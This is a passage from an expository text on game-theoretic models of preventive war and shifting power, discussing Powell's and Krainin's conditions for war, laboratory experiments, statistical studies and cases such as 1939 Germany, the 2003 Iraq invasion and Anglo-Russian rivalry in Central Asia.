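In this version, with the same small step from 0.30 to 0.35, d = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, R must hand over about 0.83 to keep D from attacking. R can do so in an ordinary round, when there is 1 to divide. If a recession cuts the round's benefits to 0.8, R cannot offer enough, and D attacks. A shift that the two states could negotiate peacefully in most years may therefore lead to war in a recession.

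### First strikes and domestic rivals

Powell's 2006 article also applies the one-round condition to first-strike advantages. Power may shift between rounds even when neither side's forces are growing, because a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to attack first.

Suppose two equal states each have a 65 per cent chance of winning if they strike first, and war destroys a fifth of the benefits. Attacking is then worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the total to either state. No division can give both states 0.52, so patient states will fight. If striking first raised the chance of winning only to 60 per cent, each would need 0.48, and an equal split would satisfy both. War becomes certain between patient states when striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a state's chance of winning by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the benefits that war destroys. With d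 = 0.2 this limit is 0.25, the same as for a single jump in power.

Fearon had treated preventive war, first-strike advantages and bargaining over strategic territory as separate commitment problems. Powell argued that they share one mechanism, in which a state that agrees to wait gives its opponent a much stronger position in the next round.

A similar problem can arise inside a government. Most bargaining models treat a state as a single actor, but the faction in power may care more about staying there than about what the country gains. Suppose R has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the benefits. If R acted as a single actor, both it and its rival would rather settle than fight as long as R's share of the benefits was between 0.40 and 0.60.

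Now suppose that R's ruling faction gets 90 per cent of whatever R holds if it stays in office and 10 per cent if it loses office. It has a 40 per cent chance of staying in office after a peaceful settlement and a 90 per cent chance after a victory. War is worth 0.33 to the faction. It expects only 42 per cent of whatever R gains by agreement, so it would accept peace only if R got at least 0.78. The rival would rather fight than concede that much. The two countries go to war even though the balance between them has not changed, because peace would shift power between the factions within R.

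The 2006 article also describes a separate mechanism, in which a state fights because deterring an attack forever would cost more than a war.

### When both sides know what they face

These models assume that both states have full information, although real governments are often uncertain about each other. Powell leaves out uncertainty to look for causes of war that would remain without it. He thinks many models of private information miss these causes because, in those models, a state that knew exactly what its opponent would accept would always rather concede that than fight.

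The approach to the Second World War suggests otherwise, because Britain became more willing to fight as a result of becoming more certain about its opponent. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, still thought that Hitler's aims might be limited. By late August 1939, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, was telling Neville Chamberlain that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the east.

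Another possible explanation for the war is that Hitler was unsure whether Britain would fight. Powell accepts that Hitler might have waited if he had been sure of British resolve, but doubts that this would have prevented a war in the long run. On 25 August 1939 Hitler ordered an attack on Poland for the next day, then cancelled it less than four hours later, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. But in the summer of 1940 Germany attacked Britain after the British had repeatedly refused to settle, when there was much less reason to think they were bluffing.

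Powell acknowledges that this is a judgement about events that never happened. The case is a good reason to study wars that better information would not have prevented. It is weaker evidence for the one-round condition, because Powell does not estimate how fast power was shifting or what each side expected a war to cost. Hitler told a conference in November 1937 that Germany's relative strength would peak between 1943 and 1945, but Powell uses the remark to explain when Hitler meant to fight, not to test the model.

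### Where such large shifts could come from

If economic growth is too slow, something else must shift power far enough in one round. Powell's condition takes the size of the shift as given. In 2004 he called this a "black box" that later research should open.

Powell thought the direct evidence for his mechanism was strongest in legislatures, where a party that gains a few seats may suddenly control the whole agenda. De Figueiredo found, as the model predicts, that fiscal conservatives were significantly more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out individual spending items, when they were politically weak and did not expect to stay in power. But legislative rules turn a narrow majority into a large amount of power, and no comparable rule governs relations between states. Powell later conceded that such evidence has limited relevance where institutions are weak.

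Allies may be a more likely source of sudden shifts between armed rivals, because a strong third party can quickly change the balance by switching sides. Fearon and David Laitin looked for such shifts in 30 civil wars chosen at random from the 139 that had begun since 1945. They found that changes in foreign support for one side tended to accompany the end of a war, and that most of these changes did not seem to result from events on the battlefield. This suggests that outside powers can alter the balance quickly, but because the study concerned how wars ended, it does not show that the prospect of such a change starts them.

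## Tests in the laboratory and in history

To learn whether an expected shift in power causes war, researchers need to know what each government expected, how much it cared about the future and what its rival could have offered. They can rarely establish this from historical records. In a laboratory, experimenters can set these conditions and see whether people fight when the models predict they will.

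### Raising the chance of another round

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley had 72 students play Fearon's 1995 game for money. The prize was worth 1 in each round, and fighting cost each player 0.2. Player R's chance of winning was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 in every later one, and the players could see this on their screens.

Every student faced the same shift of power. Tingley varied only the chance that the game would continue after each round, which was 0.3 for half of the students and 0.7 for the other half. This chance serves as the discount factor δ, because players should value a future round less if it may never take place.

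With δ = 0.7, fighting in the first round was worth 2.13 to D on average. Peace was worth at most 1.56, even if R gave D everything in the first round, so D should always have fought. With δ = 0.3, fighting was worth 0.80, and D should have accepted any first offer of 0.73 or more.

Each student played everyone else in the session once, and then once more. In the second set of games, D rejected 63 per cent of first offers with δ = 0.7 and 51 per cent with δ = 0.3. The difference is in the predicted direction, but chance alone would produce one this large about 8 per cent of the time. The difference is much clearer for offers of 0.7 or more, of which D rejected 61 per cent with δ = 0.7 and 35 per cent with δ = 0.3.

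Both rates are far from the 100 per cent and zero that the model predicts. R was partly responsible for the fighting when δ = 0.3, because its average first offer in the second set was only 0.63. When δ = 0.7, D accepted 39 per cent of offers of 0.7 or more. If R then took everything its new strength allowed, D gave up at least a quarter of what a war was worth.

Players seem to have moved closer to the prediction with experience. In the first set of games, the overall rejection rates were nearly the same, at 54 and 55 per cent. Tingley also ran the δ = 0.7 game with students on a game theory course, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who played after it were about 9 per cent more likely to reject a first offer, although the margin of error included zero.

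As in Fearon's model, fighting had a one-off cost, which was 28 per cent of the expected total with δ = 0.3 but only 12 per cent with δ = 0.7. Some of the extra fighting at δ = 0.7 may therefore reflect this lower relative cost rather than greater concern for the future.

A longer future had a larger effect in a simpler game with no declining side. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, had 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, choose between splitting a prize of 100 points each round and fighting for it. If both players chose to split, each received 50 points a round and paid 30 for arms. If either chose to fight, both still paid for arms that round, and the war destroyed 30 points of the prize. The computer picked a winner at even odds, and the winner received all 100 points in every later round without paying for arms.

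The players made this choice once in each match. All of them faced three different chances of another round:

| Chance of another round | Expected points for each player if both split | Expected points for each player if either fights | Choices to fight | Matches that ended in a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 92% |

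Fights were more common than choices to fight because either player could start one. In theory, everyone should split when the chance of another round is below a third and fight when it is higher. The jump between the first two rows fits this prediction well. But the share of players choosing to fight hardly changes between the second and third rows, even though the average gain from fighting rises from 15 points to 75. Only 54 per cent of the students fought more often at both higher chances than at zero. McBride and Skaperdas think some of the others may have disliked risk or unequal payoffs.

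This is good evidence that caring about the future can make people fight, but the reason differs from Fearon's. Here war is worthwhile because it ends the expense of arming. No shift in power was coming, and the players could not bargain because the rules fixed an equal split. The result also depends on how destructive the war is. *The Costs of Conflict* (Smith and colleagues, 2014) builds on this experiment and argues that cooperation is more likely if the damage from a conflict grows with the amount of arms.

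### Raising the declining side's odds

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) compared a larger shift of power with a smaller one. Their game had two rounds, with 10 tokens to divide in each. R proposed a division, and D could accept it or fight. A war in either round decided who got all 20 tokens, cancelled any earlier division and cost each player 5 tokens. R's chance of winning rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in one version and from 0.3 to 0.7 in the other. Eighty students in Nanjing played each version for 20 games, with new partners and roles drawn at random each time.

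In the version with the larger shift, fighting at once was worth 11 tokens to D. R could offer no more than 10 in the first round and would have no reason to offer anything in the second, so D should always have fought. In the version with the smaller shift, fighting at once was worth 9 tokens, which R could match, so there should have been no wars.

D fought in the first round in 56.6 per cent of games with the larger shift and 41.0 per cent with the smaller one. When R offered all 10 tokens, the rates were 46.8 and 25.1 per cent. Most players seem to have understood the commitment problem. With the larger shift, R offered all 10 tokens in just over half of the games, then offered almost nothing if the game reached the second round. R also had to announce in the first round its planned offer for the second. These announcements were not binding and had no measurable effect on D.

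The two versions were deliberately similar. After an offer of 10, D would gain only one token on average by fighting and had a one-in-five chance of losing 5, so a cautious D might well accept.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about the size of a shift than it appears. The two versions differ in D's odds of winning in the first round, and in this game those odds alone determine the theory's prediction. A war in the second round would cancel what D had already received, so after a good first offer D could not gain by fighting then, whether its chance of winning had fallen to 0.3 or to zero. The theory would predict peace if D's chance fell from 0.7 to zero, but war if it fell half as far, from 0.8 to 0.45. The results show how people respond when R cannot offer enough, but they do not separate this from the effect of a larger decline.

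Abbink and colleagues tested the commitment problem more directly by making R's second-round offer binding in one version, so that R could promise D the 11 tokens that a war was worth. This reduced fighting, as predicted, but by much less than the theory implies. Fighting also fell when players could exchange messages for two minutes before each game, and when the same pairs stayed together throughout, although in theory neither change should have made a difference. Raising the cost of war from 5 tokens to 9 for each player almost eliminated first-round wars when R made a large enough offer, while cutting it to 1 token made wars more common.

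### From students to governments

Each of the three experiments included a version in which the models predict peace but at least 40 per cent of games ended in a fight. This weakens the claim that a shift below the threshold is safe, although a very costly war deterred almost everyone who had received a large enough offer. Players may have fought partly out of a sense of fairness. In the two-round game, D sometimes fought in the second round, even though a war was then worth only one token to it and R's offers over the two rounds never came to less than three. A rival may therefore refuse a rising state's offer even when it is exactly what the rival should rationally accept.

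Two of these experiments used a single jump, and the third had no shift at all, so none of them tested whether gradual change keeps the peace. They do support parts of the reasoning behind gradual change, including D's difficulty in trusting later offers. An experimenter could test gradual change directly by comparing a jump from 0.3 to 0.7 with the same rise spread over several rounds.

The stakes were also tiny. Average earnings ranged from about $10 to $32, and in two experiments the players received a starting sum to cover any losses. Nobody could lose anything comparable to a city or an army. The experimenters announced the odds of winning, whereas governments have to estimate them and may disagree.

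Tingley sees no clear reason why generals or officials would respond to a longer future in the opposite way from students. He expects people with more experience of shifting power to behave more as the model predicts. He also notes that his sample included few conservatives, who were more supportive of preventive war in earlier research, so other groups might fight more often overall.

### Statistical tests of preventive war

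Wars have higher stakes than laboratory experiments, but researchers who study them have to work out what leaders expected. Data on how strong two states were in a given year do not show which of them expected to decline. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) built a statistical model to forecast states' future power and used its forecasts as a measure of what leaders expected. They found that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war rises, its rival becomes more likely to start one against it.

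Bell and Johnson found that the risk of war increases with the expected shift in power. This supports the claim that expected decline contributes to war, but it does not show that small shifts are safe. Powell's condition sets a threshold, and the risk could rise either because more pairs of states cross such a threshold or because every additional bit of decline adds some risk.

Their test also depends on leaders having expected roughly what the model forecasts. A government may overlook a rival's rise or fear one that never happens. The online teaching text *Commitment Problems* uses a simpler measure, the change in the balance of power that actually followed. But a successful preventive war stops the rise that provoked it, so this measure can miss the shifts that leaders feared most.

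Schub (2017), in *Unfair Fights*, argues that the starting balance matters as well as the shift, and that preventive conflict is more likely when the two states start out very unequal. He attributes this partly to the extra weight people give to outcomes that are certain, and partly to costs of war that vary with the initial balance. In Powell's 1999 model the starting balance hardly matters. With δ = 0.95 and war costing each side a tenth of the benefits, the step that makes war certain is 0.21 if R starts with a 10 per cent chance of winning and 0.23 if it starts with 50 per cent. If Schub is right, a step that is safe between near equals may be dangerous when R is still weak.

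His argument also implies that the moment when a rising state catches up with its rival is not especially dangerous, although many scholars have long thought it was. Kim and Morrow (1992) had reached a similar view through a different argument. They reasoned that a foreseeable shift should have the same effect on R's demands whether it brings R to 70, 100 or 130 per cent of D's capabilities. They expected D to grant those demands as R grew stronger, which would keep grievances from building up into a major war.

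Historical evidence on patience is even harder to find. Tingley describes one attempt to measure how much governments care about the future, using signs such as distant elections, fast economic growth and shared membership of international organisations. He doubts that these signs reflect only concern for the future. Leaders' statements are not a reliable guide either. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, once said that no government that thought war inevitable would be foolish enough to let the enemy choose the moment, but as he grew more cautious he compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death".

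Peaceful cases are also difficult to count. Abbink and colleagues cite the political scientist Graham Allison, who examined 16 modern cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one and found that 12 ended in war. The share of all rising powers that end up at war may be lower, because Allison's cases include only those that challenged the ruling power. If states adjust as Kim and Morrow expect, many rising states will have obtained what they wanted before any challenge took place. Counts of peaceful shifts will also miss some cases in which a government quietly drops a claim because its neighbour has grown stronger, since this may leave no record, unlike a treaty that limits two navies.

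## What changes when the shift is hidden or chosen

The models so far assume complete information and a shift that happens whatever either state does. Under uncertainty, war can also start because D offers too little, even though a deal that suits both sides exists. Much military growth is a government's choice. If R can choose whether to grow, war can become less likely, because D can threaten to attack if R arms, and that threat may prevent even a very large shift.

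### Offers to a rival whose costs are unknown

In *In the Shadow of Power*, Powell considers a D that does not know how costly R would find a war. Suppose that p = 0.5 and that R now holds only 0.20 of the benefits. R may be reluctant, in which case a war would cost it 0.20 and it will accept a share of 0.30. Or it may be willing, in which case a war would cost it only 0.05 and it will fight for anything less than 0.45. War would cost D 0.10, leaving it with 0.40. In a single round D has two sensible offers:

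| D's offer | If R is reluctant | If R is willing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (cheap) | Peace, D keeps 0.70 | War, D expects 0.40 |
| 0.45 (safe) | Peace, D keeps 0.55 | Peace, D keeps 0.55 |

D does better with the smaller offer if it thinks R is more likely than not to be reluctant. If D puts that chance at 60 per cent, the smaller offer is worth 0.58 on average and the safe one 0.55, so D runs a 40 per cent risk of war for an expected gain of 0.03. If D knew which type of R it faced, it would settle with either.

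The break-even point is one half whatever the value of p, because a rise in p raises each offer by the same amount that it lowers D's war value. This fits Powell's conclusion in the book that the moment when a rising state overtakes its rival is not especially dangerous.

The size of the step does matter if the two sides have already settled once. Suppose R holds 0.45 at p = 0.5, so neither type wants to fight, and p then rises. A willing R now wants the whole increase, while a reluctant R is still content with what it has. If D concedes nothing, it saves the increase when R is reluctant, but when R is willing it ends up in a war that leaves it 0.15 worse off than conceding would have.

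| Rise in p since the last settlement | D refuses if it puts the chance that R is reluctant above |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94% |
| 0.05 | 75% |
| 0.10 | 60% |
| 0.15 | 50% |

After a small step, D has little to gain by refusing and as much to lose as ever, so it refuses only when it is almost sure that R is reluctant to fight. This is a second argument for gradual change, separate from the commitment problem. But the table treats each round separately. A D that looks ahead has more to gain from refusing, because if R lets the refusal pass, it reveals that it is reluctant, and D can then keep refusing for some time. A reluctant R may also be able to pass for a willing one by protesting without fighting, such as by delaying the talks.

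When R could be one of many types, D can raise its offer from round to round, with less dissatisfied types settling earlier. Each offer short of the safe one carries some risk that R will fight instead of waiting for better terms. Powell interprets British and French concessions to Germany in the 1930s this way.

### Conceding in order to learn

In the 1930s Britain was unsure how much Germany wanted. *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell 1996) models a declining state, D, that is similarly unsure about a rising state, R. D would rather satisfy an R with limited aims than fight it, but would rather fight an R with unlimited aims. If there is going to be a war, D wants to fight early, while it is still strong. But if D stands firm too early, it may fight a war that a modest concession would have avoided. In equilibrium, D generally makes a series of concessions.

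The size of each shift determines how much D risks by conceding to find out whether R's aims are limited. Suppose that D can secure a long-run share of 0.50 by fighting now, or 0.70 by satisfying an R with limited aims. If D concedes and R turns out to want everything, D must fight a round later. If the shift during that round cuts D's war value to 0.40, conceding is better than fighting now only if the chance that R's aims are limited is above one in three. If a smaller shift cuts it only to 0.48, the chance need only be above one in eleven.

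Small steps thus give D time to learn what R wants, but they also make it easy for D to put off the decision for too long. This calculation assumes that R's next demand will reveal its aims. An R that wants everything can act like one with limited aims for many rounds by asking for a little each time, so that one more concession always looks small. If D loses 0.02 of its war value with each delay and learns nothing, it will lose as much after ten delays as it would from one large shift of 0.20.

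This kind of uncertainty should fade as the two sides deal with each other, and faster if they fight. Powell therefore doubts that it can explain very long wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Fearon argued that by then both sides usually understand each other's strength and resolve well. Private information explains the outbreak of such wars better than their length.

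### When R decides whether to arm

Economic growth may raise p without any decision to compete, but a country cannot acquire nuclear weapons by accident. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argued that most large and rapid shifts of power come from military investments, and that this changes the case for preventive war. A simplified version of their game has four steps:

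1. R decides whether to pay for an investment that will make it stronger from the next round on.
2. D looks for evidence of the investment.
3. D either attacks at the old odds or offers R a share of this round's benefits.
4. If D has not attacked, any investment is completed, and the two sides bargain from the new balance of power.

In the running example, p = 0.3, d = 0.2, δ = 0.9 and D makes the offers. R has one chance to invest 0.9, which would permanently raise p to 0.8.

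Suppose first that D always sees what R does. If R invests, D can expect 5.6 from attacking and at most 4.24 from peace, so it attacks. R then gets its present war value of 2.4, minus the 0.9 it invested. If R had not invested, it would have received 2.4 in peace and kept the 0.9. So R does not invest, and D has no reason to attack.

If the investment would raise p only to 0.5, D would get 6.4 by allowing it and bargaining afterwards, so D's threat to attack would not be credible. R would invest and gain slightly, ending with 2.7 after its costs, and D would adjust its offers. There is peace in both cases. In the earlier models, a jump from 0.3 to 0.8 made war certain. Here, R never makes that jump because it can see that D would attack.

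War in this game therefore requires D to be unsure whether R has invested. Suppose that D detects an investment only half the time and never detects one that isn't there. If D attacked only when it detected an investment, R would invest, because half the time it would go undetected and receive 6.0 before costs. R's average payoff after costs would be 3.3, compared with 2.4 for doing nothing. If R always invested, D would do better to attack even when it detected nothing. But if D always attacked, R would stop investing, and D would have no reason to attack.

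Both sides therefore randomize in equilibrium, so neither can predict exactly what the other will do. R invests 71 per cent of the time. When D finds no evidence of investment, it attacks half the time, which leaves R indifferent between investing and not investing. Some of these attacks occur when R has not invested.

The second column of figures below shows what happens if D expects to lose less in a war, so that attacking is worth 6.6 to it instead of 5.6:

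| | Attack worth 5.6 to D | Attack worth 6.6 to D |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that R invests | 71% | 43% |
| Chance that R does not invest and D attacks anyway | 14% | 28% |
| Share of all attacks that hit an R that has not invested | 21% | 46% |

When war would harm D less, R invests less often, but D also attacks on weaker suspicion. Debs and Monteiro prove a similar result and draw the same conclusion, that the more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely a state is to launch one against a target that is not arming.

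D could avoid all this without detecting every investment. If it could detect at least three in four, R would expect to lose by investing even if D never attacked without evidence, so there would be peace. The required rate rises if the investment costs less or the prize is larger. At a cost of 0.36, for example, D would have to detect nine investments in ten.

### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro illustrate their argument with the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. The United States is D and Iraq is R. Iraq fits that role because a nuclear weapon would have made it much harder to coerce, even though it would still have been by far the weaker state.

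United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. In early March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks. The Iraq Survey Group, which the invading powers set up to search for weapons, later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and found no significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

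The 2003 invasion of Iraq is hard to explain on the usual account of preventive war, because no shift in power was under way. In Debs and Monteiro's game, it is one of the expected outcomes. The American government could not rule out a hidden weapons programme, thought that waiting might be very dangerous, and expected a quick and easy victory. Under those conditions, a state may attack on a modest suspicion. The inspectors' failure to find a programme could not rule one out, because they would also have found nothing if it had been well hidden.

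The case fits less well in two respects. First, part of the trouble was false evidence, which the simple version of the game leaves out. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Second, the government was badly wrong about what the war would cost, and such a mistake can lead to an attack that a correct estimate would have prevented. One war also cannot test a prediction about how often such wars occur, especially when the government that started it had other motives too.

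### Wars over shifts that everyone can see

If Debs and Monteiro are right, large shifts that both sides can see should not cause war, provided R chose them. Krainin shows that war can occur without any hidden information if the shift lasts for many rounds, because small losses can add up to more than the cost of fighting. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of shift. D's threat works in the 2014 game because R makes one identifiable decision and D can attack before it takes effect. When a rival's economy outgrows D's over several decades, no single decision causes the rise, and R's government may be unable to stop it.

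Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025) combine the two ideas in *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts*. In each round of their model, R decides whether to arm, and D sees the decision. If R arms, p rises at once, so D cannot attack in time to prevent that step. R can arm up to a fixed number of times and pays for arms each time.

These payments create a new reason for war. As long as R keeps arming in peacetime, it gives up things it could otherwise buy. A war would settle the dispute and free R from that expense, so R will accept peace only if D's offers cover the cost of the arms R is using to overtake D.

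Suppose that R can raise p from 0.3 to 1 in twenty steps of 0.035, that each step reduces its benefits by 0.3, and that δ = 0.9. In a war, each side would lose a tenth of all benefits, for a total loss of 2. After the first step, R has nineteen left, and arming for nineteen more rounds would waste about 2.3 in present value. Since this is more than war would destroy, D would rather fight, even though it has complete information and a step of 0.035 is far too small to cause war under the one-round condition. D would accept twelve more rounds of arming, which would waste 1.9, but not thirteen.

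But D can also stop the rise by offering R a better share than R could get by fighting, and repeating the offer in every round for as long as R does not arm. If R arms, D goes to war. Frendem and colleagues call this a grand bargain. In the example, any permanent share for R between 0.205 and 0.40 would work. Below 0.205, R would do better to arm and accept the war, and above 0.40, D would do better to fight. Both sides gain because neither has to pay for the arms or the war.

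The arrangement lasts only while D's threat of war is believable. D would go to war after another step only because R's decision to arm again shows that many more are coming. Once twelve or fewer steps remain, D would rather give way than fight, so the threat is no longer believable. A long series of small steps may therefore be easier to stop by agreement early than late.

This result is less reassuring than the 2014 one. Wherever the bargain depends on D's threat of war, war at the outset is also an equilibrium, and the model doesn't determine which will happen. How much of R's strength comes from arms also matters. In the example, if an agreement gave R 0.40, p could rise by about 0.195 through economic growth alone before the two sides had to renegotiate, while an agreement that gave R only 0.205 would leave no room for such growth.

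Frendem and colleagues apply the model to Britain and Russia in Central Asia, where Britain feared for its hold on India. They classify the British concessions of 1873, 1885 and 1895 as appeasement because each dealt with a single dispute and left Russia free to press for more. Around the turn of the century, Russia was building railways towards the Afghan border, and British officials expected its demands to come faster. The 1907 convention covered Afghanistan, Tibet and Iran together, about 3.5 million square kilometres.

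The timing fits, but Britain had other reasons to settle, including growing worry about Germany. Russia had also just lost a war with Japan. Frendem and colleagues acknowledge that the defeat complicates their account, although they cite British diplomats who still saw Russia as a serious threat to India.

Bargains and deterrence of this kind may help explain why shifts in power predict so few wars. If a threat of war stops a government from arming, or a settlement persuades it not to, the large shift that would have followed never appears in the data. Frendem and colleagues point out that even the forecasts that Bell and Johnson used account for less than 1 per cent of the variation in conflict. They also list rapid rises that ended in peace, including that of the United States in the nineteenth century, when Britain gave up much of its influence in the Western Hemisphere.

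### Small steps that are hard to see

Deterrence and bargaining over arms both require D to notice what R is doing, and gradual change makes that harder. If D's estimates of p can be wrong by up to 0.05 in either direction, D would notice a jump of 0.20 at once. But if p rose in steps of 0.02, D could not be sure that anything had changed until the third step, when p had risen by 0.06.

R may also have an innocent explanation to offer. *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation* (Dong, 2023) studies states that drag out talks while they build arms or look for allies. Their rivals would attack if they knew that a delay was deliberate, but negotiations also stall for reasons that nobody controls. In Dong's model, a rising state can sometimes pass off its deliberate delays as unavoidable ones and complete the shift in peace. Concealment can therefore prevent a war rather than cause one, though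 it leaves D worse off.

The danger of concealment depends partly on how much R can gain before D finds out. In the example above, D is at most three small steps behind, and a loss of 0.06 would rarely be worth a war. A hidden programme that raises p by 0.5 when finished is more dangerous, because D may find out only when it is too late to act. This possibility leads D to attack on suspicion. How well rivals can track each other's AI systems matters for the same reason.

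Small unseen gains in power can still disrupt bargaining. If D makes the offers and underestimates p by 0.06, an offer it thinks is just sufficient will fall short, and R may fight. D can guard against this by conceding a little more than its estimate requires, which still leaves it better off than fighting if war would be destructive enough. R can help by showing its new strength, and it usually wants to do so once an investment is complete, because strength that D does not know about wins no concessions. Before completion, when D most needs to know about the investment, R has reason to hide it if disclosure might provoke an attack.

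## Slow shifts that last, and the discount rate

A long run of small steps can lead to war even when nobody hides anything and D foresees every step. The one-round condition compares a single step with the gains from avoiding war, so it gives the same result for a step of 0.05 whether R stops there or takes nine more. The main theoretical challenge to the claim that small steps are safe is a paper by Krainin that appeared online in 2015. He let power shift over any number of rounds, still with complete information, and derived a condition under which war is certain. It covers more cases than earlier models had shown, including some in which power shifts slowly but keeps shifting in the same direction.

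### Adding up the steps

Powell's condition depends on what R could secure by fighting in the next round. But R can also wait while its strength grows and fight in the fifth or tenth round. If R keeps growing stronger for many rounds, fighting late may be worth much more to R today than fighting early, and any peaceful arrangement has to give R at least that much.

Take a date k rounds from now and suppose that peace lasts until then. The best that D can hope for is to receive everything in each round before that date. Once the date arrives, R can go to war, so from then on R must get at least its war value at that time, and D can have only the rest. If D's war value now is larger than this best possible peace, the peace cannot last until that date. War must therefore occur if, for some k,

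D's war value now + δᵏ × R's war value after k rounds > everything there is to divide

Applying this cumulative condition means finding the date when R's discounted war value is highest. If that date is the next round, the cumulative and one-round conditions are the same.

In the running example, war destroys a fifth of the benefits (d = 0.2). Writing pₖ for R's chance of winning after k rounds, and measuring everything as a share of the total, the condition becomes 0.8(1 − p) + 0.8δᵏpₖ > 1, or

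δᵏpₖ − p > 0.25

The limit of 0.25 is d/(1 − d), the same limit that applied to a single jump between patient states when D made the offers. Here, though, R's discounted gains over many rounds count towards it.

Let p rise from 0.3 to 0.8 in ten steps of 0.05. The table gives the left side of the condition for four possible dates:

| Rounds from now | δ = 0.90 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
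| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 10 | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

The first row shows the one-round condition, which never comes close to 0.25. The cumulative condition gives the same answer at δ = 0.90 and δ = 0.95, but at δ = 0.98 it implies that war is certain. The result changes near δ = 0.963.

At δ = 0.98, the whole stream of benefits is worth 50, and D expects 28 of it from a war now. Receiving everything for ten rounds would be worth 9.1 to D. After that, R could insist on its war value of 32, leaving D with 18, which is worth 14.7 today. The best peace D could get is therefore worth 23.9, about 4 less than a war. The small steps don't help D, because a patient D cares almost as much about the final balance of power as it would if R reached it in one jump.

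### How far, how long and in what pattern

With one-year rounds, the switch at δ = 0.963 corresponds to a yearly discount rate of about 3.8 per cent. Spreading the same rise over more years lowers the rate at which war becomes certain:

| Years for p to rise from 0.3 to 0.8 | Rise per year | War is certain if the yearly discount rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 45% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 7.8% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 3.8% |
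| 20 | 0.025 | 1.9% |
| 40 | 0.0125 | 0.9% |

Slowing a rise can therefore help, but how much slowing is needed depends on how patient the two sides are. If D discounts the future at 1 per cent a year, doubling the time from ten years to twenty makes no difference, since the condition holds in both cases. The total shift in power matters however patient they are, because the condition cannot hold at any discount rate if R gains less than 0.25 in all. A limit on R's final strength would therefore protect more reliably than a limit on its speed, at least against the kind of war that no bargaining procedure could avoid.

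This protection depends on war destroying a fixed share of the benefits. If war instead causes each side a one-off loss of 4, a rise in p of only 0.2, from 0.3 to 0.5 in four steps, satisfies the condition at δ = 0.99. With a one-off loss, any lasting rise in p, however small, satisfies the condition once δ is close enough to 1.

R's discounted war value also depends on how p rises. It grows as long as p's percentage increase each round exceeds the discount rate. When p rises by the same amount each round, that percentage falls as R gets stronger. A step of 0.05 is 17 per cent of 0.30 but less than 7 per cent of 0.75. With δ = 0.90, the discount rate is 11 per cent a round, so R's discounted war value stops growing once p reaches about 0.45. This is why the first column of the earlier table peaks after three or four rounds and then declines.

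If R's chances instead multiply by the same factor each round, the growth rate stays constant, so comparing it with the discount rate gives the same result throughout the rise. If p grows by 3 per cent a round and the discount rate is 5 per cent, a future war is never worth more to R than a war today, and the condition fails even if the rise goes on for a century. If p instead grows by 5 per cent a round from 0.3, it reaches 0.8 after about twenty rounds. War is then certain if the discount rate is below roughly 1.9 per cent, the same threshold as for twenty equal steps.

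### Why the war may come late

Krainin also found that a shift which causes war may do so only after a delay. The condition implies that peace cannot last until the chosen date, but not that D will attack in the first round. Although D is strongest at the start, it may prefer a few more rounds of peace before the fastest part of R's rise begins.

Suppose that δ = 0.98, that D makes the offers, and that p rises by 0.01 a round for five rounds and then by 0.05 a round until it reaches 0.8. D's expected payoff is 28 if it attacks at once and at most 25.9 if peace lasts through the whole rise, so there will be a war at some point. But during the five slow rounds, D can keep all the benefits and lose very little strength. If it attacks after those rounds, its expected payoff is 28.3. R also gains from the delay. It receives nothing during the slow rounds, but it fights when p is 0.35 instead of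 0.30, which raises its expected payoff from 12 to 12.7.

An observer of the first five rounds would see a rising state and a declining one at peace, with no dispute or bargaining failure. That peace would not show whether the shift was safe. Statistical studies that match each year's shift in power with wars in the following year could miss such a case.

Krainin presents his result as a link between the bargaining models and power transition theory, which A.F.K. Organski and Jacek Kugler developed. That theory explains major wars by the rise of a challenger over decades, which fits badly with models in which everything depends on one round. The link is partial because power transition theory gives special importance to the moment when the challenger catches up, and the cumulative condition does not. For example, with δ = 0.98, war is certain if R's chances rise from 0.05 to 0.45 in ten equal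 steps, even though R never becomes the stronger side.

The longer time scale also fits 1914 better than Fearon's single jump did. But the condition assumes that both sides know the whole timetable, and nobody in 1914 knew what the Russian army would look like ten years later.

If D thinks R's rise may stop, it has a reason to wait that it would not have if it expected the present trend to continue. In the earlier example of ten equal steps at δ = 0.98, a three-in-five chance that R's growth stops for good when p reaches 0.5 lowers the figure to compare with 0.25 from 0.35 to 0.24, so war is no longer certain.

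### When the condition fails

Like the one-round condition, the cumulative condition is sufficient for war, but its failure does not guarantee peace. In the same ten-step example at δ = 0.95, the condition gives 0.18, well short of 0.25, yet war still occurs if R makes the offers. D expects 11.2 from fighting at once. R can give it the whole of the first round, worth 1, but after that D can count only on its new war value, worth 9.88 today. The total of 10.88 is less than 11.2, so D attacks over a step of 0.05.

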